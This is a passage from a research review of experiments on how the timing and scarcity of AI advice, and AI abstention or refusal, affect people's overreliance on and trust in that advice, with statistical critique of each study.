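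Variety may explain the extra overreliance. People in the mixed condition had to find their own answer first on two thirds of the puzzles, so they may have seen a recommendation that came with the puzzle as a welcome chance to save effort. Response times give this idea some support. Without timers, people in the mixed condition spent 60 seconds on AI-before cases and 95 seconds on AI-after cases, compared with 76 and 79 seconds in the constant conditions. So the mixed group seems to have worked faster when the recommendation came first and slower when it didn't, although the difference from constant AI-before was only marginal. With timers, AI-before cases took about the same time in both conditions (43 and 41 seconds), and the extra overreliance disappeared.

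In one sense, advice was also scarcer than "two thirds" implies, because AI-before advice fell from every puzzle to one in three. If people think of an immediate recommendation and a later one as different kinds of help, this was a large cut. A condition with AI-before advice on half the puzzles and no advice on the rest would have removed AI-after from the comparison, though people would still have alternated between working alone and working with help.

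### What time pressure does

Swaroop and colleagues think the scarcity effect disappeared under time pressure because people were already overrelying so much that scarcity couldn't increase it further. Time pressure raised overreliance on constant AI-before advice in experiment 2 from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). They add that their timers created fairly strong pressure, so a smaller scarcity effect might remain under milder pressure.

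The numbers fit this explanation badly. An overreliance rate of 59% is well short of a ceiling, and the mixed group in experiment 1 reached 65% with timers even though half of its advice was AI-after. More importantly, if scarcity had no effect, the AI-before cases in the mixed condition should also have had a rate of about 59%. The AI-after rate would then have to be 29% to bring the overall mixed rate to 44%, and that is 15 points lower than under constant AI-after. If the AI-after rate instead stayed at 44%, the AI-before rate was also 44%, and mixed presentation reduced overreliance on AI-before advice by 15 points.

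Either way, the test with timers is more informative than a typical null result, because it almost certainly rules out an effect as large as the one without timers. There, scarcity seems to have raised the AI-before rate by 23 points. The same increase with timers would put that rate at 82%, which would leave a rate of only 6% for the AI-after cases.

But experiment 1 makes it hard to conclude that time pressure removes the effect in general. In that experiment, the mixed group's overall rate was higher than the constant AI-before group's by eight points without timers and nine with them. In experiment 2, it was nine points higher without timers but 15 points lower with them. Based on the standard errors, the difference between the two results with timers is about two and a half times what chance would typically produce. Habits carried over from shifts with timers can't explain this, because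 if anything they should have made experiment 1 look more like the timed half of experiment 2, and it looks like the untimed half. Shorter shifts with breaks between them might have mattered, or one of the groups may have contained an unusual number of people who follow advice.

It's uncertain whether time pressure generally makes people rely more on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which people moved 48% of the way towards the AI's estimate without time pressure and 54% with it (p = 0.017). This supports experiment 2, but the increase is a third as large. Swaroop and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Shiye Cao, Catalina Gomez and Chien-Ming Huang that used only AI-after advice. Giving people less time to form a first answer did not consistently increase their reliance, and giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced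 it. This makes sense, since keeping an answer is quicker than changing it. With AI-before advice, accepting the recommendation is often quickest. So time pressure may push people towards whichever answer is easiest to give, and its effect on reliance would then depend on when the advice appears.

### No effect for AI-after

Noti and Chen gave all their advice after people had made a first estimate, so AI-after is the part of the puzzle experiments most like their study. But Swaroop and colleagues found a scarcity effect only for AI-before. They suggest that people trusted their own answers more because they had worked longer on them. The puzzles took 50 to 60 seconds, compared with about ten seconds for each of Noti and Chen's defendants.

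This is plausible. In the pilot studies, participants at first solved many puzzles in under 20 seconds without a mistake, and the researchers then made the puzzles harder until they took about a minute. Someone who has spent a minute following a chain of rules has a reason for their answer, while someone who has glanced at a defendant's record and typed "40%" may have very little attachment to theirs.

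Besides time, the tasks differ in whether people can check the AI's advice. Participants could check the AI's medicine against the rules on the screen, but nobody can check whether a defendant's risk is 40% or 50%. A wrong recommendation is easier to reject when the mistake is visible, however often the AI gives advice. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use quick puzzles with checkable answers and slow estimates that can't be checked.

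There may also never have been much of an effect to reproduce, given the doubts about screen wording and prior agreement with the algorithm in Noti and Chen's experiment. The puzzle experiments avoid both problems because they randomized both the condition each person was assigned to and the type of assistance on each mixed case. They detected no effect for AI-after, but this is only weak evidence against a scarcity effect in Noti and Chen's setting. Each person in the mixed condition saw only two or three poor AI-after recommendations, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

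### Some people overrely throughout

Every comparison between constant and mixed presentation involved different people, so differences between people matter. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a more reliant half and a less reliant half, and checked whether a person's group in the first part of the session predicted their group in the second. It did in both experiments, with and without timers (p < 0.0001 in each test). The strength of these associations suggests that about seven in ten people stayed in the same half, compared with five in ten by chance. The underlying tendency is probably steadier than that, because each person saw few poor recommendations, which makes the measure noisy. But if the researchers pooled the conditions before dividing people, some of the stability would come from the type of assistance, which also stayed the same throughout.

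The one exception was in experiment 1, where people's behaviour in a first shift without timers did not predict their behaviour in the next three (p = 0.64), whereas behaviour in a first shift with timers did (p = 0.006). The researchers took this as a sign that people change how they work once they have experienced time pressure. A more mundane explanation is that a five-minute shift without timers contained only about six puzzles, and the first two recommendations were always good, so there was very little opportunity to measure overreliance.

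A tendency to overrely on AI that lasts for 20 minutes may not be a personality trait. The researchers measured the "Big Five" traits and need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking hard) and found no significant link to overreliance. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) looked for a link again, using the same puzzle, in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. People with a lower need for cognition overrelied more in the first experiment (p = 0.038), but the difference was not significant in the second (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues suspect that overreliance depends on the task, the form of the assistance and perhaps how willing someone feels to make an effort that day.

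### A partial replication

The second 2025 experiment, with 526 participants, comes closest to replicating the scarcity result. After about six minutes of mixed presentation, one group continued with it, another switched to AI-before on every puzzle, and two more switched to policies that accounted for how much people overrelied. Everyone had timers throughout.

In an exploratory analysis of the less reliant half of participants, Swaroop and colleagues separated wrong recommendations from suboptimal ones. People who stayed with mixed presentation followed 18% of the wrong advice and 55% of the suboptimal advice. They mostly rejected wrong medicines and settled for acceptable ones, which a single overreliance rate may not show. Under the policy tailored to this half of participants, which gave advice on every puzzle, people followed 41% of the wrong advice. Reliance was also higher with constant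 AI-before than with mixed presentation.

Timing could account for most of this difference, which looks like the opposite of a scarcity effect. All the wrong advice under the tailored policy was AI-before, whereas about half of it was AI-after under mixed presentation. If people in the mixed group ignored every wrong AI-after recommendation, they must have followed about 36% of the wrong AI-before ones to reach 18% overall, which is close to the tailored policy's 41%. So under time pressure, mixed presentation may reduce overreliance or make little difference, but there is no sign that it increases it. This agrees with experiment 2 of the earlier study but not with experiment 1.

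The finding that people follow more poor advice when assistance comes and goes still depends on a single comparison between two groups of about 46 people, who solved puzzles about aliens without a timer. The scarcity effect had appeared only in that condition, and the 2025 experiments couldn't retest it because their timers were always on. Wolczynski and colleagues couldn't either, because their AI never gave bad advice.

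## Does an AI that sometimes stays silent gain its users' trust?

When an AI declines to answer, a user could conclude that the answers it does give are reliable, or that it isn't much good. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports both reactions among users of AVA, an AI tool for policy and development research that sometimes replies "I don't know". One user found the tool very useful even when it gave no answer, and another compared it to an honest person who admits ignorance and suggests somewhere else to ask. A third said "I'm just going to go and use Google" if AVA kept failing to answer.

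The personal-finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues measured how confident people were in an AI's recommendations and how often they accepted them. It is the most direct test so far of whether people are more willing to accept an AI's advice when it sometimes gives none.

### Eight financial decisions

The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data. They recruited 600 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Two thirds came from the general pool. The researchers chose the other 200 to get enough people at the extremes. Of these, 100 had active trading accounts and at least an equal say in their household's finances, and 100 had little to do with their household's finances. After exclusions, 455 people remained.

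Before starting, participants rated themselves from 1 to 5 on three statements, such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment". The 115 people who averaged 3.67 or more counted as experts, with no qualification required.

In one decision, the participant has $5,000 to invest for three to five years and can tolerate moderate ups and downs. The options are a single technology stock, a low-fee stock index fund, a savings account, cryptocurrency, or a split between stock and bond funds with a little cryptocurrency. The researchers counted the index fund and the split as good answers and the other three as poor ones. Participants chose an option and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer. The response was usually 150 to 250 words of financial reasoning, which the researchers had prepared with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants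 never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

On the first two tasks, the AI confirmed everyone's good choices and corrected their poor ones. On two of the next four tasks, chosen at random, the abstention group got no advice, while the constant-advice group saw a recommendation for a good option they hadn't picked. On the last two tasks, the AI recommended to everyone a good option they hadn't picked, and the researchers recorded whether they switched to it.

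Each task had two good options, so the AI could recommend a change to every participant and still be right. If there had been only one right answer, the researchers would have had to either give bad advice to participants who had chosen correctly or measure acceptance only among those who had made a mistake.

The researchers also deliberately kept the quality of the advice equal between the groups. A real system would normally withhold its weakest recommendations, so the rest would be better on average, and people might accept more of them for that reason. In this study, all the advice was sound and the researchers withheld some of it at random, so better advice can't explain any difference between the groups.

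### Opposite changes that cancel out

| Acceptance on the last two tasks | Constant advice | Abstention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% (55 people) | 53.3% (60 people) | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else | 73.4% (158 people) | 68.1% (182 people) | −5.3 points |
| All participants | 64.3% (213 people) | 64.4% (242 people) | +0.1 points |

The researchers had predicted that abstention would have a more positive effect on experts than on non-experts, and it did (p = 0.016, or 0.027 without statistical controls). We can therefore be fairly confident that the two groups responded differently, but much less confident about the size of either response. The fall among non-experts could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2). For the experts' rise without controls, the published standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 32 percentage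 points.

The bottom row of the table comes from weighting each acceptance rate by the number of people behind it:

constant advice: (55 × 38.2% + 158 × 73.4%) / 213 ≈ 64.3%

abstention: (60 × 53.3% + 182 × 68.1%) / 242 ≈ 64.4%

There was therefore no scarcity effect on average. The margin of error is about eight points, small enough to rule out the 13-point rise that Noti and Chen's results would suggest.

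The average depends on who is in the sample, though, and this sample deliberately included extra people from both ends of the expertise scale. If a share *s* of users consider themselves expert, and the two changes in the table are right, then

average change = 15.1 × *s* − 5.3 × (1 − *s*).

The change in average acceptance is zero when the share of experts, *s*, is 26%. Since 25% of the participants were experts, the effects nearly cancelled partly because of who happened to be recruited. With 10% experts, abstention would lower average acceptance by about three points, and with 50% it would raise it by about five. A 13-point increase would require about 90% experts.

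That makes it hard to explain the difference between this experiment's results and Noti and Chen's by expertise. Probably few of their crowd workers considered themselves experts on criminal defendants. If they resembled the non-experts here, withholding advice should have left acceptance unchanged or slightly lower, but it more than doubled between Update and Random. However, the two experiments withheld very different amounts of advice, and nobody has tested whether people who feel like novices respond differently when advice becomes very rare.

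### Confidence in the advice did not rise

Showing AI advice less often could make people rely on it more by increasing their trust in it. If people assume that an AI gives advice only when the advice is worthwhile, they should be more confident in its recommendations and so more willing to accept them. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this using the ratings from 0 to 100 that participants gave after each recommendation.

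People whose AI sometimes abstained were not more confident in its advice. On the last two tasks, non-experts rated their confidence in the advice at 65 on average in the abstention group and 69 in the constant-advice group, while experts rated theirs at 76 and 78. Neither the effect of abstention (p = 0.112) nor the difference in that effect between experts and non-experts (p = 0.489) was significant.

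Greater trust is unlikely to explain why the experts' acceptance rose from 38% to 53%. People who were more confident in a recommendation did accept it more often. But even if that relationship is causal, confidence would have to rise by about 29 points to produce that increase. The experts' ratings are precise enough to make a rise of more than about six points unlikely, and six points would add only about three percentage points to acceptance. People may still pay more attention to occasional advice without having more confidence in it, which these ratings wouldn't detect.

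Other experiments find that abstention doesn't make people trust an AI more. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans an AI's responses to 18 general-knowledge questions. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of them, depending on the group. People who saw refusals didn't rate the remaining answers as more accurate (p = 0.79) or more confident. Their overall evaluation of the AI, which covered trust, competence, warmth, usefulness and willingness to use it again, was no different either (p = 0.70).

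People disliked the refusals, rating their satisfaction with an unexplained one at about 1.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. They were more satisfied with false answers, even though they rated those as less accurate than true ones. A brief reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with a refusal to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four. So users can be annoyed by each refusal without thinking less of the system overall.

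As in the finance experiment, people differed in ways the average didn't show. Nahar and colleagues measured need for cognitive closure, which is how strongly someone wants definite answers and dislikes uncertainty. Among people with a high need for closure, ratings on the five-point scale were 0.41 points higher for the AI that always answered than for the AIs that sometimes refused (p = 0.003). People with an average or low need showed no significant preference.

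In both experiments, users had no good reason to trust the remaining advice more. Wolczynski and colleagues withheld sound advice at random. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, half of the answers were false in every group, however often the AI refused, so people who rated those answers no higher were right. An AI that withheld its worst answers might earn more trust over time, particularly if users could find out how good the rest were.

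*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) studied an AI that abstained on ambiguous cases. The 108 participants judged whether each of 30 phrases described a laptop or a jacket. On the ten most ambiguous phrases, one version of the AI suggested the correct label, another abstained, and a third suggested the wrong label. Their average trustworthiness ratings were 5.8, 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7 respectively, and did not differ significantly. Papenmeier and colleagues concluded that abstaining doesn't appear to damage an AI's credibility. However, the version that was wrong on a third of the phrases got about the same ratings as the one that was always right. If participants didn't notice the errors, it isn't surprising that abstaining made no difference to their ratings. With only about 36 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of half a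 point.

### Did abstention raise acceptance or prevent a decline?

Experts may have accepted advice more often under abstention because the missing advice made them more receptive, or because constant advice made them less so. Wolczynski and colleagues compared experts' acceptance before and after the two groups' experiences diverged. That point was the first task with no advice for the abstention group, and the first task on which the AI recommended a good option different from theirs, whatever they had chosen, for the constant-advice group. The analysis included only tasks on which the expert's first answer was poor, because in the early tasks the AI disagreed only with poor answers.

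| Experts' acceptance after a poor first answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Constant advice | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Abstention | 60.6% | 67.2% |

The groups started close together (p = 0.78) and ended 25.8 points apart (p = 0.013). Most of the gap came from the fall under constant advice. The small rise under abstention was not statistically significant (p = 0.55). The researchers conclude that abstention preserved experts' acceptance but did not raise it, and they attribute the decline to the mental effort of weighing one recommendation after another.

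This is a reasonable reading of the figures, but they come from only 182 decisions. The decline under constant advice was only marginally significant (p = 0.082). Showing that abstention prevented the decline would require a significant difference between the two groups' trends, and the published estimates give a p-value of about 0.13 for that difference. The researchers report a significant result from a larger analysis (p = 0.022), but that analysis compares abstention's effect on the trend among experts with its effect among everyone else. Non-experts moving in the opposite direction would contribute to that result.

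The last two tasks also used a different set of financial scenarios from the first six, so some of the change over time may be due to the scenarios. Both groups got scenarios from the same sets, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than either group's trend.

The same distinction applies to Noti and Chen's experiment. They compared average influence over all 50 defendants, so the low figure in Update could come from a long decline. If so, people in Update should have followed the algorithm nearly as much as people in Random on the first few defendants, then followed it less and less. The experiment's public data could show whether this happened. A large gap from the first recommendation would suggest that the wording on the screen mattered more than repetition, since nobody had yet had time to tire of the advice.

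### Silence or fewer disagreements

The two groups also differed in how often the AI contradicted them. Over the first six tasks, it disagreed with people in the constant-advice group 3.05 times on average, compared with 1.02 times in the abstention group. Wolczynski and colleagues deliberately included two of the constant-advice group's disagreements to imitate the low-value advice that an abstaining system would suppress. As a result, they compared withholding advice with giving unusually contrary advice, and the experts may have got tired of being contradicted.

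Earlier research makes this a serious possibility. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Most people felt sure of their answers in the first 20 cases, and the model agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Without feedback on who was right, participants relied more on the model in later cases if it had agreed with them more often.

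Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) explain in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that someone who is certain of an answer has to conclude that anyone who disagrees is wrong, whereas someone who was guessing learns much less from a disagreement. In the finance experiment, experts' average confidence in their first answers on the third to sixth tasks was 74 out of 100, and non-experts' was 52. Two extra disagreements could therefore have lowered experts' trust in the AI more than non-experts', which would explain why only experts accepted less advice under constant presentation.

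Wolczynski and colleagues reply that, among the 55 experts who got constant advice, the number of disagreements did not predict later acceptance (p = 0.95). Acceptance fell further among those who had met fewer disagreements (from 56.7% to 38.2%) than among those who had met more (from 56.7% to 45.8%). The effect still differed between experts and non-experts after the researchers controlled for disagreements (p = 0.022).

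These replies are weaker than they look. With so few experts, the first result is compatible with each disagreement lowering acceptance by as much as 13 percentage points. The constant-advice group faced two more disagreements than the abstention group, so a drop of about 7.5 points per disagreement would account for the whole 15-point gap. The comparison is also unfair because, beyond the two built-in disagreements, the AI contradicted people only when they had answered badly. People who faced more disagreements had therefore made more mistakes. If they were less sure of themselves and more open to help, this could have hidden any resentment the disagreements caused.

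The confidence ratings are better evidence against the idea that disagreement convinced experts the AI was unreliable. If it had, the constant-advice group should have had less confidence in the AI's recommendations than the abstention group, but the two groups' ratings were about the same. Disagreement might still have irritated experts without changing their opinion of the advice.

Adding a third group could largely settle the matter. This group would get ordinary advice on every task, with the AI confirming good choices and correcting only poor ones. Its members would see about 1.6 disagreements over the first six tasks, close to the abstention group's 1.0. Another test would be to tell everyone in the finance experiment how accurate the AI is. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, agreement mostly stopped affecting reliance once people knew the model's overall accuracy, so if disagreement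 explains the experts' behaviour, the gap between the groups should shrink.

### Instructions that praised the AI

The description the abstention group read before starting could also have raised acceptance. It promised recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you" and said these reflected high confidence. This was untrue, because chance decided when the AI gave advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues reply that if the instructions were responsible, they should have had an effect from the start. Yet experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the AI first withheld it. They add that non-experts read the same instructions and, if anything, became less willing to accept advice.

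The early comparison includes too few decisions to rule out a difference of 25 points or more. Confidence in the advice is more informative, because everybody rated it on the first two tasks. It averaged 78 in the abstention group and 79 in the constant-advice group, so the flattering description seems to have made very little difference at that stage. It could have mattered later, when people saw "No advice available" and were reminded that the AI was supposed to be selective. The researchers accept that they can't rule this out. Testing the explanation and the silence together makes sense for designing a product, but it doesn't show whether experts would respond the same way if advice were missing without a good explanation.

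The instructions also affected who stayed in the study, because the researchers excluded people who misunderstood when their AI would give advice, as well as those who failed attention or bot checks. If they assigned about 300 people to each group, they excluded about 87 from the constant-advice group and 58 from the abstention group, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Unequal losses can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. The remaining participants in the two groups had similar perceived expertise, and similar confidence and accuracy in the first two tasks. This is reassuring, but the groups could still have differed in other ways, such as attentiveness.

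### Experts in their own opinion

With only 115 experts, the result might depend on the cut-off for expertise, so the researchers repeated the analysis with other cut-offs. The coefficients below show how much more positive the effect of abstention was for experts than for everyone else, on the log-odds scale used in logistic regression.

| Minimum score to count as an expert | Experts | Coefficient | Standard error |
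|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 219 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 3.33 | 174 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 3.67 (used in the study) | 115 | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| 4.00 | 52 | 1.31 | 0.65 |
| 4.33 | 30 | 2.07 | 0.95 |

The effect grows steadily as the definition gets stricter, and it is significant from 3.67 upwards. The researchers think this shows that abstention helps only people who regard themselves as real experts. But the rows aren't independent, because the 30 people in the last row are also in all the others. A few very confident people with unusual responses could produce much of the pattern. It helps that the result was also significant when the researchers used the full expertise score with no cut-off (p = 0.032), and that the effect was in the same direction in a pilot study with 113 other people.

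These experts differed from everyone else mainly in their confidence. Across all eight tasks, 73% of their first answers were good, compared with 70% for the others. When Wolczynski and colleagues replaced perceived expertise with measured accuracy, they found no sign that more accurate people responded differently to abstention (all p-values were above 0.27). They conclude that people's responses to abstention depend on their perceived rather than actual competence.

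That conclusion is plausible but not firmly established. The accuracy measures are weak because they came from only two or six questions. On the six-question measure, the difference between someone who got half the answers right and someone who got them all right could be nearly as large as the difference between experts and non-experts. People also weren't assigned to feel expert. Some of those who did came from the sample with trading accounts, and they may have differed in experience, income or attitude to AI.

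The experts' general reluctance to accept advice fits other findings, though. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice, and those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than others did. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes helped them judge their abilities more accurately, and those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. But those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately afterwards, possibly because they now thought they were better than the AI.

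If perceived expertise changes how people respond to abstention, such a tutorial should change that response too. Researchers could randomly give some participants feedback that lowers their opinion of their own skill, then see whether abstention still increases their acceptance of the AI's advice. This would separate the effect of feeling like an expert from the effects of other differences between people who feel like experts and people who don't.

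### Only good advice to accept

Every recommendation was sound, so accepting one could never be overreliance. Rejecting one was underreliance when the expert's first answer was poor, and the AI's abstention seems to have reduced such rejections. After the groups' experiences diverged, experts in the constant-advice group rejected 59% of the recommendations that would have improved their answers, compared with 33% in the abstention group.

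Wolczynski and colleagues also checked whether abstention raised acceptance mainly when switching would improve the expert's answer. On the last two tasks, the increase in acceptance was marginally significant when the expert's first answer was poor (p = 0.055) and not significant when it was good (p = 0.21). They tentatively interpret this as a sign that abstention encouraged experts to accept advice when they needed it.

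But the estimated increase was positive in both cases, and the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. Experts may have become more willing to accept any recommendation, whether they needed it or not. If so, they would also accept more mistakes from an AI that is sometimes wrong.

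## Why would rarer advice carry more weight?

Noti and Chen conjectured that people get used to constant advice, and that they value occasional advice more. These are separate explanations, and there are at least two others. Users might assume that an AI that often withholds advice gives it only when it is likely to be right. Or weighing recommendations might be tiring, so that people consider each one more willingly when there are fewer. All four could raise acceptance, but they lead to different predictions about who will be affected and whether people will follow more wrong advice.

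### Getting used to it

Habituation means responding less to something as it recurs. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues write in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it, then automatically compare later warnings with that model. The closer the match, the less attention the new warning gets. The model fades during a break, so the response partly recovers. Changing the warning's appearance can also revive the response.

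In their field experiment, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones for three weeks. Before each download, they saw a list of the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting their photos. Among students who always saw the same warning design, the share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55%. Among those whose warnings kept changing appearance, it fell only to 76%. Nothing bad happened in either group when students ignored a warning, so even if some learned this, it can't easily explain the 21-point difference.

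Constant AI advice resembles the unchanging warnings because the message around each recommendation looks the same, even though the recommendation varies. The warning study gives a rough idea of how much habituation might matter. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each additional warning multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 0.97. At a typical point in Noti and Chen's experiment, someone in Update had seen about 19 more recommendations than someone in Random. If AI advice lost influence at the same rate as the warnings, those 19 recommendations would multiply the odds of acceptance by about 0.6. That would lower Random's 68% acceptance rate to about 56%, still well above the 30.5% in Update.

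So habituation at that speed would explain less than a third of the gap. People could habituate faster to AI advice, since Noti and Chen's participants judged 50 defendants in about 20 minutes, whereas the students saw about five warnings a day and could recover overnight. But people who notice a security warning usually obey it, while someone who pays more attention to a recommendation may notice what is wrong with it.

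Evidence from medicine gives less support to habituation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City who got computer reminders about things like vaccinations and cancer screening. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. At that rate, a clinician who gets four reminders per visit would accept them about half as often as one who gets two.

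This looks like a scarcity effect, and Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that the number of reminders competing for attention at once mattered more than how long clinicians had been seeing them. If repetition over time were the cause, clinicians should respond well to a new reminder and then gradually lose interest. The researchers followed six new reminders, and only one peaked early and then declined. It was for flu vaccination, and it probably became less useful as more patients got vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders aren't many, though, and the paper cites another study in which doctors' response to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

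In the personal-finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, self-rated experts who always got advice accepted less of it over time, as habituation would predict. But their acceptance fell more steeply than everyone else's (p = 0.024). Habituation doesn't obviously explain this difference, because both groups saw the same number of messages in the same format.

### Valuing what is scarce

Commodity theory, which the psychologist Timothy Brock proposed in 1968, holds that people value a commodity more when it is harder to get, provided that it is useful and one person can pass it on to another. Michael Lynn's 1991 meta-analysis of tests of the theory found that scarcity tends to increase value. Barton's *Scarcity tactics in marketing* describes a similar effect in shopping, where people want a product more and are more inclined to buy it when it might become unavailable.

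Brock intended the theory to cover information as well as objects, so it could plausibly apply to advice. However, wanting something is different from believing it. A shopper who finds the last jacket in a shop only has to decide whether they want it. Someone who sees an algorithm's estimate of 40% has to decide whether it is more accurate than their own. They could be glad to have the estimate and still think it is wrong. If they ignore it, they lose only its help on that one case, whereas a shopper who leaves the jacket may not get another chance to buy it.

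The reason for the scarcity matters too. Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of supply and demand on ratings of object value*, asked 200 female undergraduates to rate cookies that were either scarce or abundant. The students valued scarce cookies more when high demand had caused the shortage than when an accident had. Advice that a computer withholds at random is more like the accidental shortage, because nobody else wants the advice and its absence is unrelated to its quality. So perceived value should have had a relatively weak effect in Noti and Chen's Random treatment, yet people there followed the advice more than twice as often as people in the Update treatment.

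The theory also doesn't fit the difference between experts and novices in the finance experiment. Verhallen found that scarcity increased the value of a good only for people already attracted to it. The people most attracted to financial advice were presumably the self-rated novices, who accepted much more of it than the experts did. Withholding some advice should have made the novices more willing to accept the rest, but their acceptance fell slightly and the experts' rose.

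None of this rules out an effect of perceived value, because nobody has measured it directly in these experiments. Wolczynski and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each recommendation, which reflects whether they thought it was right more than whether they were glad to have it. A better measure would be how much of their bonus participants would give up to see the next recommendation.

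### What silence implies

A user may also follow occasional advice more because they think it is better, and sometimes they will be right. Suppose an AI is 90% accurate on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 50% accurate on the other half, which makes it 70% accurate overall. A user working alone is right 75% of the time on both halves, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI gives advice on every question and the user can't tell the halves apart, they should keep their own answers.

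Now suppose the AI gives advice on only half the cases. The table shows what happens over 100 cases if the person always follows the advice they see.

| Cases with advice | Accuracy of the advice shown | AI right when the two disagree | Final answers correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75 |
| 50 chosen at random | 70% | 44% | 72.5 |
| The 50 where the AI is 90% accurate | 90% | 75% | 82.5 |

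Following the advice is rational and raises accuracy when the AI gives it only in cases it is good at. But if the cases are chosen at random, the advice is no better than when it was always shown, so relying on it more is a mistake.

It can be an understandable mistake, though. A person who doesn't know how the AI chooses its cases should follow the advice if they think there is more than a 25% chance that it selects the ones it is good at. At exactly 25%, they would expect the advice to be 75% accurate, the same as their own answers:

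0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 70% = 75%.

Research on alarms suggests that people adjust their responses to how useful a signal has been. Ancker and colleagues describe probability matching, the tendency to act on a signal about as often as doing so helps. In their data, acceptance of reminders fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. These repeats were probably less informative. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient-monitoring devices, also links frequent false alerts to staff ignoring alarms, including ones that could indicate a patient was deteriorating.

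But hospital staff can often find out whether an alarm was justified. Noti and Chen's participants never learned what the defendants had done, so they could judge the advice only by what they saw on the screen and what the researchers had told them. The Random treatment is therefore a good test, because Noti and Chen told its participants that the cases with advice were chosen at random. In the Learned and Omniscient treatments, by contrast, the message shown with the advice said that the participant's "current prediction is likely to have high error".

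The quality of the advice also differed. When shown, the algorithm's estimate was more accurate than the person's own about 52% of the time in Random, 65% in Learned and 100% in Omniscient. Yet Noti and Chen found no significant differences in responsiveness between the three treatments. Telling people that the advice was there to correct a likely error seems to have raised acceptance by about five percentage points at most, whereas the gap between Random and Update was 38 points.

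Participants may have ignored or forgotten the instructions. Some may also have taken silence to mean that the algorithm agreed with them, because advice in Random never appeared when it matched the participant's own estimate, and they could have noticed that the algorithm only disagreed with them. They would then have thought that it agreed with them on about three quarters of the cases, when the real figure was about one in six. In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, people relied more on a model that had agreed with them, so this misunderstanding could have increased reliance, but nobody asked participants what they thought silence meant.

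The finance experiment gives little support to the inference explanation either, because people's confidence in the advice did not rise even though the instructions invited this inference.

### The effort of weighing advice

When people receive a recommendation after answering a question themselves, they have to understand it, compare it with their own reasoning and decide which to believe. If they do this many times, they may start rejecting advice just to avoid the effort, which Wolczynski and colleagues call cognitive burden. They cite a study of radiologists in which two of three departments found an AI tool so demanding to use that they stopped considering its results.

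Burden should affect experts and novices differently. Experts already have an answer they are happy with, so a recommendation mostly adds work. Novices find the question difficult, and a recommendation can save them work. Hospital staff quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* similarly said that useful alerts saved time and supplied information that was unfamiliar or easy to forget.

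This explanation fits the clinical reminder results better than habituation does, because acceptance was lower when more reminders arrived in the same visit. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who got more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept them. Ancker and colleagues think an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many medicines, might explain the second result.

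The finance experiment tested burden more directly. After the last decision, participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale, including "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI."

| Average burden (1 to 5) | Constant advice | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Abstention was associated with half a point less burden among experts and no difference among non-experts. This difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.024).

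Wolczynski and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They first estimated how much abstention reduced burden, then how much more advice people accepted when they reported less burden. Combining these, they estimated that lower burden raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2). Abstention raised acceptance by 15.1 points in total, so lower burden explains about 15% of the increase on their best estimate and about 40% at the top of the interval.

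The researchers nevertheless attribute the different responses of experts and non-experts to reduced burden. One apparent reason is that the remaining effect of abstention in their model, after allowing for burden, was almost exactly zero. But they modelled this remaining effect as the same for everybody. Experts and non-experts changed in opposite directions, and these changes nearly cancelled out in this sample, so the remaining effect would have been close to zero even if burden had played no part.

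Even the 2.3 points may not be causal. The researchers measured burden only at the end, to avoid influencing people's decisions, and they acknowledge that the result fits their explanation but doesn't demonstrate it. Experts who had just accepted the AI's advice might remember it as easier to deal with, so accepting it could have lowered the reported burden, rather than the reverse. The constant-advice group also faced about two more disagreements with the AI, which could have made the advice seem harder to assess and less welcome.

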